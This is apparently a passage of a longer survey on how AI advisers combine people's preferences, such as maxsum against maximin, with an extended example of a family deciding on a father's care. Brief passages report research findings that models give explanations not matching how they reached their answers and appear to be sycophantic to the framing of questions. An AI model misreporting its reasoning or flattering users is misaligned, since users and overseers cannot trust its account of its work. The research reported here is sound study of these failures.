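Users may influence a model's judgment more by selecting damaging facts about the other person than by defending themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small changes to 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. The most effective way to shift blame to the other person was to mention that this person had done the same kind of thing before.

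Changing the point of view, for example by retelling the story in the third person, altered 24.3% of the verdicts. Trivial edits altered 7.5%, about as many as asking the same question again. The form of the request mattered more. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they received just the story, which is closer to how people ask for advice. These are judgments of blame, so they are only indirect evidence about how a simulated father would score a residential home, but they suggest that a user who keeps rewording her story has a fair chance of getting the answer she wants.

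Rewriting the account in the third person before estimating any scores might help. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that first-person accounts of conflicts at school and work often drew support for the user, while third-person versions more often drew detached readings, though its dataset was small. But rewriting can't restore what the user left out. If she never mentions that her father dreads residential homes, every simulated version of him will lack that fear. The adviser could ask the father and the brother for their own accounts, but the brother could then falsify his again.

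## What people judge to be a fair compromise

Neither the axioms nor the defences against manipulation leave a single rule standing. Researchers have therefore also asked people which compromises they consider fair.

### The sum against the product

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested maxsum against the Nash product, which multiplies the scores. Adults in the United States were asked to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups, and to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits, shortened journeys, lowered the cost of a visit or lengthened lives.

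The two rules usually agree, so the researchers had to look for cases where they don't. They generated tables in which each group gains 1, 51 or 101 units, and the rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657. (When gains could take any value from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed in 17% of tables.) One example shows dollars saved on the average medical visit:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
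|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

With only these three values, the rules can disagree in just one way. The sum is higher when two groups get 101 and the third gets 1, while the product is higher when everyone gets 51.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. In the bar chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, and in the three-dimensional chart, the proposal with the largest product was the box with the largest volume.

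| What participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both charts | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing would give each option 33%. When the rules favored the same option, people who saw only numbers chose it little more often than that, so many of them probably struggled with the task. The answers given with charts are therefore better evidence. Both charts raised support for the product rule, even the one that made the sum easy to see.

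These answers also fit maximin, because 51 is a higher minimum than 1. But Moore and colleagues tested cases where the product and maximin differ, and people again strongly preferred the product. They also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size where the two rules differed.

The experiment is weaker evidence against adding scores than it first appears, because its numbers were dollars, days, minutes and years, not scores for how good an outcome is. If the benefit of a saving equals the square root of its amount, for example, proposal three has the larger total benefit, 21.4 to 21.1. Someone who picks proposal three may reject adding, or may be adding benefits that grow more slowly as the amounts get larger. Asking for a "compromise" may also have steered people towards the equal option.

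In existing data, the two rules disagreed in only about 1% of cases: 1,521 of 98,694 from a collection of moral dilemmas and 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine. Moore and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on how the numbers are set up.

They also gave the task to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the rules' steps. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the rules agreed on tables of 1, 51 and 101, it beat chance only if the prompt described the steps for the product. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. A conference abstract of the work, *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), reports that people and capable models both prefer the product. That is true where the rules disagree, but a model that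 fails the easier cases, where they agree, can't be relying on the product alone.

All these models date from early 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer models on a related task, predicting how fair people will find a restaurant recommendation.

### Television clips and restaurants

Studies of group recommendation cover more rules. In the first experiment in *Group modeling* (Masthoff, 2004), 39 computing students saw three viewers' ratings of ten video clips and chose which clips the three should watch together if they had time for one clip, two clips, and so on up to seven. Seven students' choices matched the additive rule throughout, five matched least misery, and five matched an additive rule that excludes any clip someone strongly dislikes. Almost all the students first chose a clip the viewers had rated 9, 9 and 8 rather than one rated 10, 1 and 10.

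Some students cared about equality even when it helped nobody. Eight picked a clip rated (6, 6, 5) before one rated (6, 9, 7), although the second was better for two viewers and no worse for the third. Two students said they looked at how far apart the ratings were.

In the second experiment, 22 university staff imagined being one of the viewers and judged how satisfied each of the three would be with sequences produced by different rules. The multiplication rule's sequence was the only one for which every judge rated every viewer's satisfaction at least 4 out of 7. Masthoff called multiplication the most promising rule and suggested dropping least misery from further study.

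The evidence for that is thin. Only seven or eight people judged each sequence, and the sequences from the product rule and the least misery rule had the same first five clips. The sixth clip was rated (10, 3, 7) in the product rule's sequence and (6, 6, 5) in the least misery rule's. Judges often complained that a viewer had missed a favourite, and the clip rated (6, 6, 5) was nobody's favourite. The students had mostly tried to avoid bad clips, whereas the staff gave more credit for good ones. In a sequence, a viewer can put up with one bad clip because better ones follow.

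Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, ran two larger experiments. In the first, 399 people read about four friends choosing a restaurant, with these ratings out of 5:

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Rules that pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | maximin |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | maxsum, approval voting, majority |
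| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | maximum-score rule |

Approval voting here counts the ratings above 3, and the majority rule picks the restaurant that most members like. Each participant saw one recommendation and rated how fair it was, whether the friends would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied. Participants rated restaurant C lowest on all three questions. They rated maximin's recommendation as fairer than those of approval voting and the majority rule, but not significantly fairer than maxsum's. Since the other three rules all recommend B, the experiment offers only modest support for choosing the restaurant with the higher minimum rating.

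The second experiment varied the pattern of disagreement. Its 288 participants judged recommendations for groups of five people choosing among ten restaurants. Each group had already visited a rule's first three choices, so participants judged its fourth. This allowed the experiment to include a rule under which members take turns choosing.

| Pattern | Tastes in the group | What worked |
|---|---|---|
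| Uniform | all similar | the maximum-score rule and taking turns |
| Coalitional | two opposed camps | taking turns |
| Divergent | all different | maxsum |
| Minority | four similar, one different | not the maximum-score rule, which did worst |

The maximum-score rule does well in uniform groups because members have similar tastes, so one person's 5 suggests that the others will like the restaurant too. In a minority group, the 5 may come from the person nobody else agrees with.

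In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot and colleagues tried to choose the rule for each group automatically. They trained OLMo 3 7B, a small language model, on the ratings from Barile's second experiment and on reasons a larger model had invented for those ratings. The trained model predicted how people would judge the recommendation from each of six rules, and the system used the one with the best predicted ratings. A new sample of 284 people then rated the results on a scale from −3 to 3.

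| Recommendation from | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | **0.82** | 0.68 | **0.81** |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | **0.70** | 0.74 |
| Maxsum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Maximum-score rule | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

These averages differ little, and the overall effect of the rule on fairness wasn't statistically significant. The pattern of tastes had a much larger effect, and it changed which rule did well. In groups with two camps, people rated the model's choices as significantly fairer than maxsum's. The study used only 16 groups, though, and about 40 people judged each rule.

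Models without this training predicted people's judgments less well. Llama 3.1 8B's fairness ratings averaged 1.82, compared with 0.55 for people's ratings, and varied far less. Waterschoot and colleagues report that even a model with 235 billion parameters did worse than the small trained models, so an adviser can't assume that a larger model will better predict what people find fair.

### Choosing before knowing one's place

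Rawls and Harsanyi made opposite predictions about which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position, a condition Rawls called a veil of ignorance. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether groups under this condition would agree unanimously, and whether they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

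Groups did reach agreement, usually on maximizing average income subject to a floor that nobody could fall below. This rule, a total with a floor, fits neither prediction. A group that sets a floor accepts that the worst-off person may get less than they could have had, provided that person has enough.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 people, that applied the idea to an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields that ranged from poor to rich. The other three members were computer-controlled, although most participants believed they were human. The participant chose between two principles for the assistant, which were to help the most disadvantaged members or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose after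 learning which field they would have, and others chose before. Participants expected a bonus of up to £1.50 for their harvest, depending on its size.

In the second study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen that principle, 72% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. The effect was similar in the third study, where participants played the game in real time. It was larger in the first and fourth studies, but those were small and their estimates are imprecise.

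Participants then learned that they would have a new field and chose again. In the second study, some people had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, had benefited from that choice, and would now do better under the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had first chosen the larger harvest, about 30% kept their choice, whether or not they had made it behind the veil.

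Caution about risk doesn't seem to explain the choices. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness as a reason accounted for 51%. But people may mention fairness to justify a choice they have already made, so the 51% doesn't prove that concern for fairness caused the choice.

Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles, one that helps the worst off and one that ignores them. Participants who wanted a high total with a guaranteed minimum had to pick one of the two. Their result is therefore compatible with the 1987 result, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles of this kind next.

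### Why the answers differ

| Experiment | Who judged | Choices offered | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | outsiders | three proposals | the product's option |
| Masthoff, first experiment | outsiders | ten clips | no single rule, but avoiding strong dislikes |
| Barile and colleagues, second experiment | outsiders | one recommendation at a time | different rules for different groups |
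| Frohlich and colleagues | people who would be affected | several principles | high average with a floor |
| Weidinger and colleagues | people who would be affected | two principles | helping the worst off |

People reject the option with the largest total when it leaves somebody with almost nothing, but they rarely give the worst off absolute priority when a middle option is available. The product, the total with a floor anywhere from 3 to 5, and maximin all pick the paid carer in the example of the family deciding about the father's care, so the family wouldn't need to decide which of these rules best describes public opinion.

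The stakes affect which rule people prefer. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that people favour different rules for decisions about cars, apartments and financial services than for restaurants and films. One difference is whether someone who loses out can be compensated later. Taking turns works well for monthly dinners, but it can't compensate a father who has sold his house to pay for a residential home.

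The number of people on each side also matters. In Moore and colleagues' tables of 1, 51 and 101, the disputed choice always set two groups against one, so the results can't show what people would choose if ninety-nine groups stood to gain and one to lose. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) varied the share of people who gained or lost and the size of the gains. The choices showed several of the biases found in gambling. If the analogy with gambling holds, people may give a small minority's loss more weight than a sum would.

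Having a stake in a decision can push people's judgement in either direction. Participants who knew they had a rich field in the harvesting game had a reason to favour the larger total, and the veil removed that reason. But self-interest isn't the only influence. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. A veil also doesn't always lead people to favour the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*.

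People may respond differently to a rule than to its results. In Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study, participants saw charts of the harvests and principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a significant effect. The study was small, so it may have missed a real effect. But the words "most disadvantaged" could also have prompted people to think about fairness in the earlier studies.

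Barile and colleagues, by contrast, found that explaining the rule behind a recommendation did not change the ratings. Their explanations described arithmetic more than moral reasons, and participants could already see how each friend had rated the restaurants. One explanation was also hard to believe, because it justified maximin's choice on the grounds that nobody "has a real problem with it", although two of the four friends had rated the restaurant 2 out of 5.

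People may not fully understand the rule they are judging. *With friends like these, who needs explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) compared maxsum, maximin and approval voting in groups with one dissenter, and found that the rule affected how well people understood the recommendations. People can also endorse a principle and then choose against it. *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences* (Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen, 2023) studied this possibility by asking participants about principles and having them choose between income distributions. A designer who only asks people about principles, or only has them choose between options, may get an answer that the other method would contradict.

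### What public judgment can contribute

These experiments can help an adviser predict which recommendations people will accept. They also undermine the idea that adding scores is a neutral default that needs no defence, since most participants rejected the option with the largest total in the cases designed to test it. The experiments can also show which judgments last. A principle that people keep after it stops benefiting them is more plausibly their considered view than one they abandon.

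A common judgment can still be a mistake. An adviser that copied the students who put (6, 6, 5) ahead of (6, 9, 7) would make two people worse off and nobody better off. Those students may have misread the table, or they may have thought greater equality justified the loss, but their number doesn't show whether they were right. Weidinger and colleagues likewise say that their evidence can inform the choice of principles for AI but can't settle it, because that choice is about what should happen.

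The experiments also avoid the hardest problem with real scores, which is knowing whether one person's 2 means the same as another's. Participants read how many dollars each group would save, or that the friends had used the same five-point scale. Even if every participant had favored the product, an adviser still wouldn't know where zero lies on the brother's scale.

Participants also disagree with one another. Even with charts to help them, participants in Moore and colleagues' main test chose the option with the largest total score 14% of the time. A designer who adopts whichever rule most participants prefer has chosen it by majority vote, and someone in the minority can reasonably ask why a majority vote should decide the matter.

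## Which rule language models apply, and who decides

People who ask a chatbot what a group should do rarely name a rule for combining its members' preferences, and the chatbot usually answers anyway. Du measured how often this happens, which rule the answers fit, and what changes when the request says who may choose the rule.

### Two people and five options

Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 2,000 tables in which two people rate five options. Half the tables contain random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other half contain star ratings, from 0.5 to 5, that pairs of users gave to the same films on the website MovieLens. In 1,200 of the tables, maxsum and maximin pick different options, as in this one:

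| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Each model received each table with three requests. The first asked for a joint recommendation without saying who should choose the rule. In the second, the user kept that choice, telling the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and to consult the user if reasonable approaches disagreed. In the third, the user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation of it.

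The next table shows how often the models recommended a single option when maxsum and maximin disagreed.

| Model | Nobody mentioned | User keeps the choice | Model may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The 0.08% is one reply out of 1,200. When the user kept the choice of approach, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. They still usually made a recommendation when both people had the same favourite. GPT recommended that option every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%. A sentence or two in the request is therefore enough to stop these models from choosing the rule themselves, but users have to know that there is a rule to choose.

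The models differed more when the two people had different favourites but maxsum and maximin agreed. When the choice was left to the user, GPT recommended an option in 1% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and Claude in 65%. GPT's low rate is defensible, because a third rule might favour a different option. For example, maxsum and maximin both rank (6, 6) above (10, 0), but the maximum-score rule ranks (10, 0) higher.

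### Which rule the answers fit

When the models did recommend an option, they picked maxsum's winner this often:

| Model | Random scores, nobody mentioned | Random scores, model may choose | Film ratings, nobody mentioned | Film ratings, model may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

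Nearly all the other recommendations were the option that wins under maximin. In the example above, when the models were free to choose, GPT and Qwen picked option 3 and Claude picked option 4.

Inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain these differences. When Du named the rule, the models found the right option in all 1,500 trials. Nor does any model have a fixed allegiance. GPT looks like a firm supporter of adding on the random scores, but it is close to evenly split on the film ratings. Permission to choose moved Claude and Qwen towards maxsum in both settings, while it moved GPT away from maxsum on the random scores. (That request also asked for an explanation, which may account for some of the shift.)

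When sent an identical request a second time, GPT changed its choice in 8.0% of cases, Claude in 20.4% and Qwen in 10.0%. Presenting the same scores as a choice of restaurants or trips changed 14% to 24% of choices, depending on the model.

Even so, Claude wasn't choosing purely at random. If it had picked maxsum's winner at random 44% of the time, two runs would have differed in about half the cases instead of a fifth. The scores seem to influence the choice, possibly through a rule between maxsum and maximin, such as the Nash product. This rule picks the same option as maximin in Du's example, where the product is 16 for option 4 and 9 for option 3, but the same option as maxsum when the options are (10, 4) and (5, 5). Du compared the choices with only two rules, so the percentages can't distinguish a model that multiplies the scores from one that switches between adding them and protecting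 the worse-off person.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording or the roles that come up most often. In the example of the family deciding about the father's care, a brother who states his objections firmly could gain influence without changing any of his scores.

### Following a rule, picking one and explaining it

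Du's tables held only ten scores each, and larger tables are harder for models. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* tested four small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people rating up to 50 options. Each request described in words the rule the model had to apply. Phi-4, the largest model, was nearly perfect on tables of up to 80 scores, but all four models did worse once tables reached about 100 scores.

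The models' average accuracy was 82% for the maximum-score rule, 62% for maxsum and 58% for maximin. The 82% is inflated because many options in a large table tie for the highest score, and the test accepted any of them.

The layout of the table also affected accuracy. With 200 scores, Phi-4 found a correct option 53% of the time when the request listed everyone's scores option by option, and 24% when it listed them person by person. Adding three worked examples raised its accuracy on the largest tables from 57% to 85%. Asking the model for an explanation barely helped. An adviser can avoid the problem by leaving the arithmetic to a program, as the Social Choice Language Model does.

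A model's explanation is also a poor guide to the rule behind its answer. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* showed four small models how invented groups of four had rated 25, 50 or 75 options. The models had to return a top ten and explain how they had chosen it, but were not told which rule to use.

With 25 options, Gemma 3's lists were most similar to the maximum-score rule's, with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for maxsum's and about 0.67 for random lists. Yet 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging the ratings, which would give the same list as maxsum. Because 0.95 and 0.91 are close, this only suggests that the explanations don't match how the model chose its lists.

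Other explanations were uninformative. With 25 options, 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations cited popularity without defining it, for instance by saying that the group liked the items. Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity in 11% of cases with 25 options and 64% with 75, although the options were numbered items with no descriptions. The researchers suggest that the models may have mixed several criteria. A family that reads "I averaged everyone's ratings" has little assurance that the adviser did so.

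A system can also pick a rule openly, as the trained model did in the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues. For the 16 groups in the user study, the model picked maxsum six times, taking turns four times, maximin and the maximum-score rule twice each, and approval voting and majority once each. It used the maximum-score rule only for groups with similar tastes.

This system can at least name the rule it used. But its choice is hard to predict for groups split into two camps, where the choice matters most. In a further test with 40 groups, it used each of the six rules at least once for such split groups. It is also slow, because it needs 30 model calls per group, which can take several minutes.

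### Values that change with the task

Other researchers have studied models' attitudes to fairness by having them allocate something scarce. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients, treating each task as an opportunity to work. The recipients were smaller language models of unequal ability, so giving most of the tasks to the most capable ones produced more successes but left the others with little to do.

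Efficiency was the number of successes divided by the cost of the answers. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received, so an equal split would score 1. The overall score was the product of the two. The table compares six of the models with three simple strategies.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
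| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 0.483 | 61.7 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Choose whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the figures are weak evidence for that. No model reached an efficiency of 70, while a simple strategy of favouring efficient recipients reached 122. GPT-5 High was both less fair and less efficient than Claude Sonnet 4, which a preference for efficiency over fairness can't explain. Shi and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. The models near the bottom relied heavily on the ability ratings they received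 at the start, even when the recipients' results didn't support those ratings.

The allocations were easy to shift. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also gave ten models instructions that promised rewards for equal allocations or threatened penalties for unequal ones. Both raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while efficiency fell by 7.3 points with promises and 6.3 points with threats. Threats affected Claude Sonnet 4 the most, raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 17.9 points. Gentler appeals to social norms or shared values raised average fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

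Some of this is ordinary instruction-following, since the added text stated what the operator wanted. But it means whoever writes an adviser's background instructions can shift the balance between total benefit and equality, and a family that never sees those instructions won't know.

Models can look egalitarian in other tasks. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on medical dilemmas, and all favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics. They mostly treated justice as equal shares, and less often as help for those in greatest need. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most models were more likely than people to call a division fair when it was envy-free (nobody would rather have someone else's share), and less likely to accept divisions that met only weaker standards.

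Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to place models on the scale between maxsum and maximin. They assumed that a model compares outcomes by a power mean of the losses to different groups, with a known weight for each group. Because these are losses instead of scores, the exponent $p$ runs from 1 at the utilitarian end to infinity at the maximin end, where only the largest loss counts. Each choice between two outcomes narrows the range for $p$. Suppose two equally weighted groups would lose (6, 2) under one plan and (5, 4) under another. The first plan has the smaller total loss but the larger worst loss. If a model picks the first plan, its $p$ is below about 2.15. The next question splits the remaining range, and on average ten questions or fewer were enough.

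The answer depended on where the search began. In a disaster relief scenario, searches that started from $p=1$ finished near the utilitarian end for all four models, and searches that started from infinity finished closer to the egalitarian end. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models were sycophantic and stuck to whatever position the early questions seemed to imply. Another possibility is that no single $p$ describes the models' choices, since the search would return a number even then. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 appeared more utilitarian than Llama 4 in this scenario, but developers should be wary of such rankings.

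### Four candidates for choosing the rule

If models don't have a stable rule of their own, someone has to give them one. For the family, choosing the rule nearly decides the father's care, because each rule selects a different option. Maxsum selects A (he moves in with the user), maximin selects B (the paid carer), the maximum-score rule selects C (the residential home), and a weighted sum that counts the brother double selects D (he moves in with the brother).

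The user is the obvious person to choose the rule, because she asked for the advice, will have to act on it, and knows things about the family that no table contains. But she also has a stake in the outcome. If she can pick any of the four rules after seeing the results, she can pick the maximum-score rule, which gives her a 10 and her father a 1. Even if she can pick only maxsum or maximin, she is still choosing between an 8 and a 5 for herself.

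Du's example has the same problem. The model asks "you" whether to add the scores or protect the lower one, but your answer also determines whether you get a 1 or a 4. Letting the user choose respects their authority over the model, but the other person in the table has just as much at stake and isn't in the conversation. Asking for the rule before showing any scores would help a little, though users can usually guess which rule will favor them.

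Asking all the stakeholders to choose the rule has the best claim to legitimacy, since they all have to live with the result. But if they have seen the table, each has a reason to vote for the rule that picks their own favourite. Nobody would then vote for maximin, the only one of the four rules that gives everyone at least 5. If they could choose only between maxsum and maximin, the user and father would vote for maxsum and outvote the brother.

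Counting those votes also requires a rule, so people still have to decide which rule to use unless they all agree. Agreement is more likely before people know what they stand to gain, as in the experiments behind a veil of ignorance. Even then, some stakeholders, such as a father with advanced dementia, may be unable to take part, and few people would discuss aggregation rules before a decision as small as choosing a restaurant.

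A developer can set the rule before any family uses the adviser and has no reason to prefer this brother to this sister. It can also test the rule on thousands of tables and publish it. However, a developer's customers are its users, not their relatives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, aimed for models "aligned with the needs of users and developers" and sought to prevent serious harm to users or others. A brother facing two exhausting years might not count as a case of serious harm, and then nothing in those aims would give his score much weight. (OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.)

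A single default would also ignore that people tend to favour different rules in different settings. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that lets researchers, practitioners and communities choose the rule for their own setting. They cite a concern that development teams often control the design of such systems, although their values may differ from those of other people affected. In the framework, a separate agent represents each stakeholder, a voting rule combines the agents' rankings, and the system measures how much each stakeholder influenced the result. A carers' charity that favours no particular relative could use something similar to set one rule for every family it advises. Forster, Müllner and colleagues haven't yet tested the framework.

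A model left to choose the rule can respond to details that no default anticipated, such as the brother's illness. Forster and colleagues also cite a comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a formal voting rule tended to raise overall utility. The comparison tested only one such rule. But the results above show that repeating a request, changing the setting or reordering the questions can change the outcome, so two families with the same scores could get different advice and neither could find out why. Forster and colleagues add that when agents negotiate in words, those that go first or argue more fluently can dominate.

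### A rule for picking rules

A formal procedure could choose the rule instead. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose one called Aggregation by Consistency. It starts from a list of acceptable rules and works as follows:

1. Split the people who evaluated the options into two groups at random.
2. Apply each rule to both groups separately and measure how much its two results disagree.
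3. Repeat this for many splits, and choose the rule with the least disagreement on average.

A rule that gives similar results for both halves of a group depends less on who was asked. This idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two panels judge the same submissions. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

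Berker and colleagues argue that a procedure of this kind makes it harder for a powerful person, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, to change the rule to their own advantage. The procedure also gives a reason for rejecting the other rules. But someone has to draw up the list of acceptable rules, and the list matters because a rule that always returned the same ranking, whatever people thought, would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude that rule by accepting only rules that treat all people alike and all options alike.

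The method doesn't work for a small family. With three people, every split that includes everyone puts one person on one side and two on the other. In each of these splits, maxsum, maximin and the maximum-score rule each pick one option for the single person and a different option for the pair, so the method can't be used to distinguish between the rules.

In a large group the procedure can tell the rules apart, but not in a way that an egalitarian would accept. If one person strongly objects to an otherwise popular option, maximin may reject the option in the half that includes that person and choose it in the other, while the averages in both halves hardly differ. The procedure therefore tends to count the weight maximin gives to a single person as inconsistency. That is reasonable when the people are reviewers estimating the quality of a paper, but much less so when the objector would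 have to move house.

### One winner, several winners or no verdict

The adviser can tell the people affected which rule it used, whoever chose that rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public clarity about how models behave matters for fairness as well as safety. The same argument applies to a single recommendation, which an adviser could present in at least three ways.

The shortest answer gives one recommendation and the rule behind it. The adviser might suggest the paid carer "because nobody scores it below 5", and add that moving in with the user has a total score one point higher. The brother, if he sees these two sentences, has a specific claim to agree or disagree with. The stated rule has to come from the calculation itself, because an explanation that a model writes afterwards may describe a different rule. The drawback is that readers may take the first option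 named as the correct answer and overlook the other rule.

Alternatively, the adviser can show the winner under each of several rules, as the models in Du's experiment did when the user kept the choice. This makes any disagreement clear, and if the rules agree, the adviser can simply say so. For the family, maxsum would give A, while maximin and the Nash product would both give B.

Someone still has to decide which rules to show. Adding the maximum-score rule and a double weight for the brother would put all four options on the list, leaving the family with the same options they started with. It would also give the user a respectable-sounding reason to choose the residential home. If only the user sees the list, she still makes the final choice alone. Du studied the models' replies but not what users did with them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people choose more fairly after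 seeing two winners.

The third approach, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), gives no verdict. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose it in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) for questions about what people ought to do or think. The model picks a suitable population, which the user may be able to change, and asks simulated members for their views. It then combines their answers into a reply that shows whom it consulted and how representative the reply is. Kraiczy and colleagues explain that a reply about compulsory military service might cover both the need for defence and what young people would give up.

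Milli and colleagues argue that when a question has no correct answer, the main danger is that a model steers people towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. The argument is strong for questions such as whether adult children should take in their parents. The user could learn how other daughters and other brothers see the question without the adviser telling her what to think.

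An opinion survey can't replace the scores of the people involved, though. The father's fear of residential homes matters to this decision even if most people his age don't share it. The family also has to choose a plan. If the adviser gives no verdict, the user may weigh the views herself and favour her own interests.

SAGE also involves aggregation. Someone has to choose the population and the number of viewpoints. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of simulated people can stand in for a much larger population, because the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population's size. Their guarantee of proportional representation is approximate, and it weakens if the simulations don't accurately reflect the people they represent. It also covers only the selection of viewpoints, not the writing of a reply based on them, which they leave to future work. Condensing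 ten viewpoints into three paragraphs still requires choosing which comes first, how much space each gets and which to leave out.
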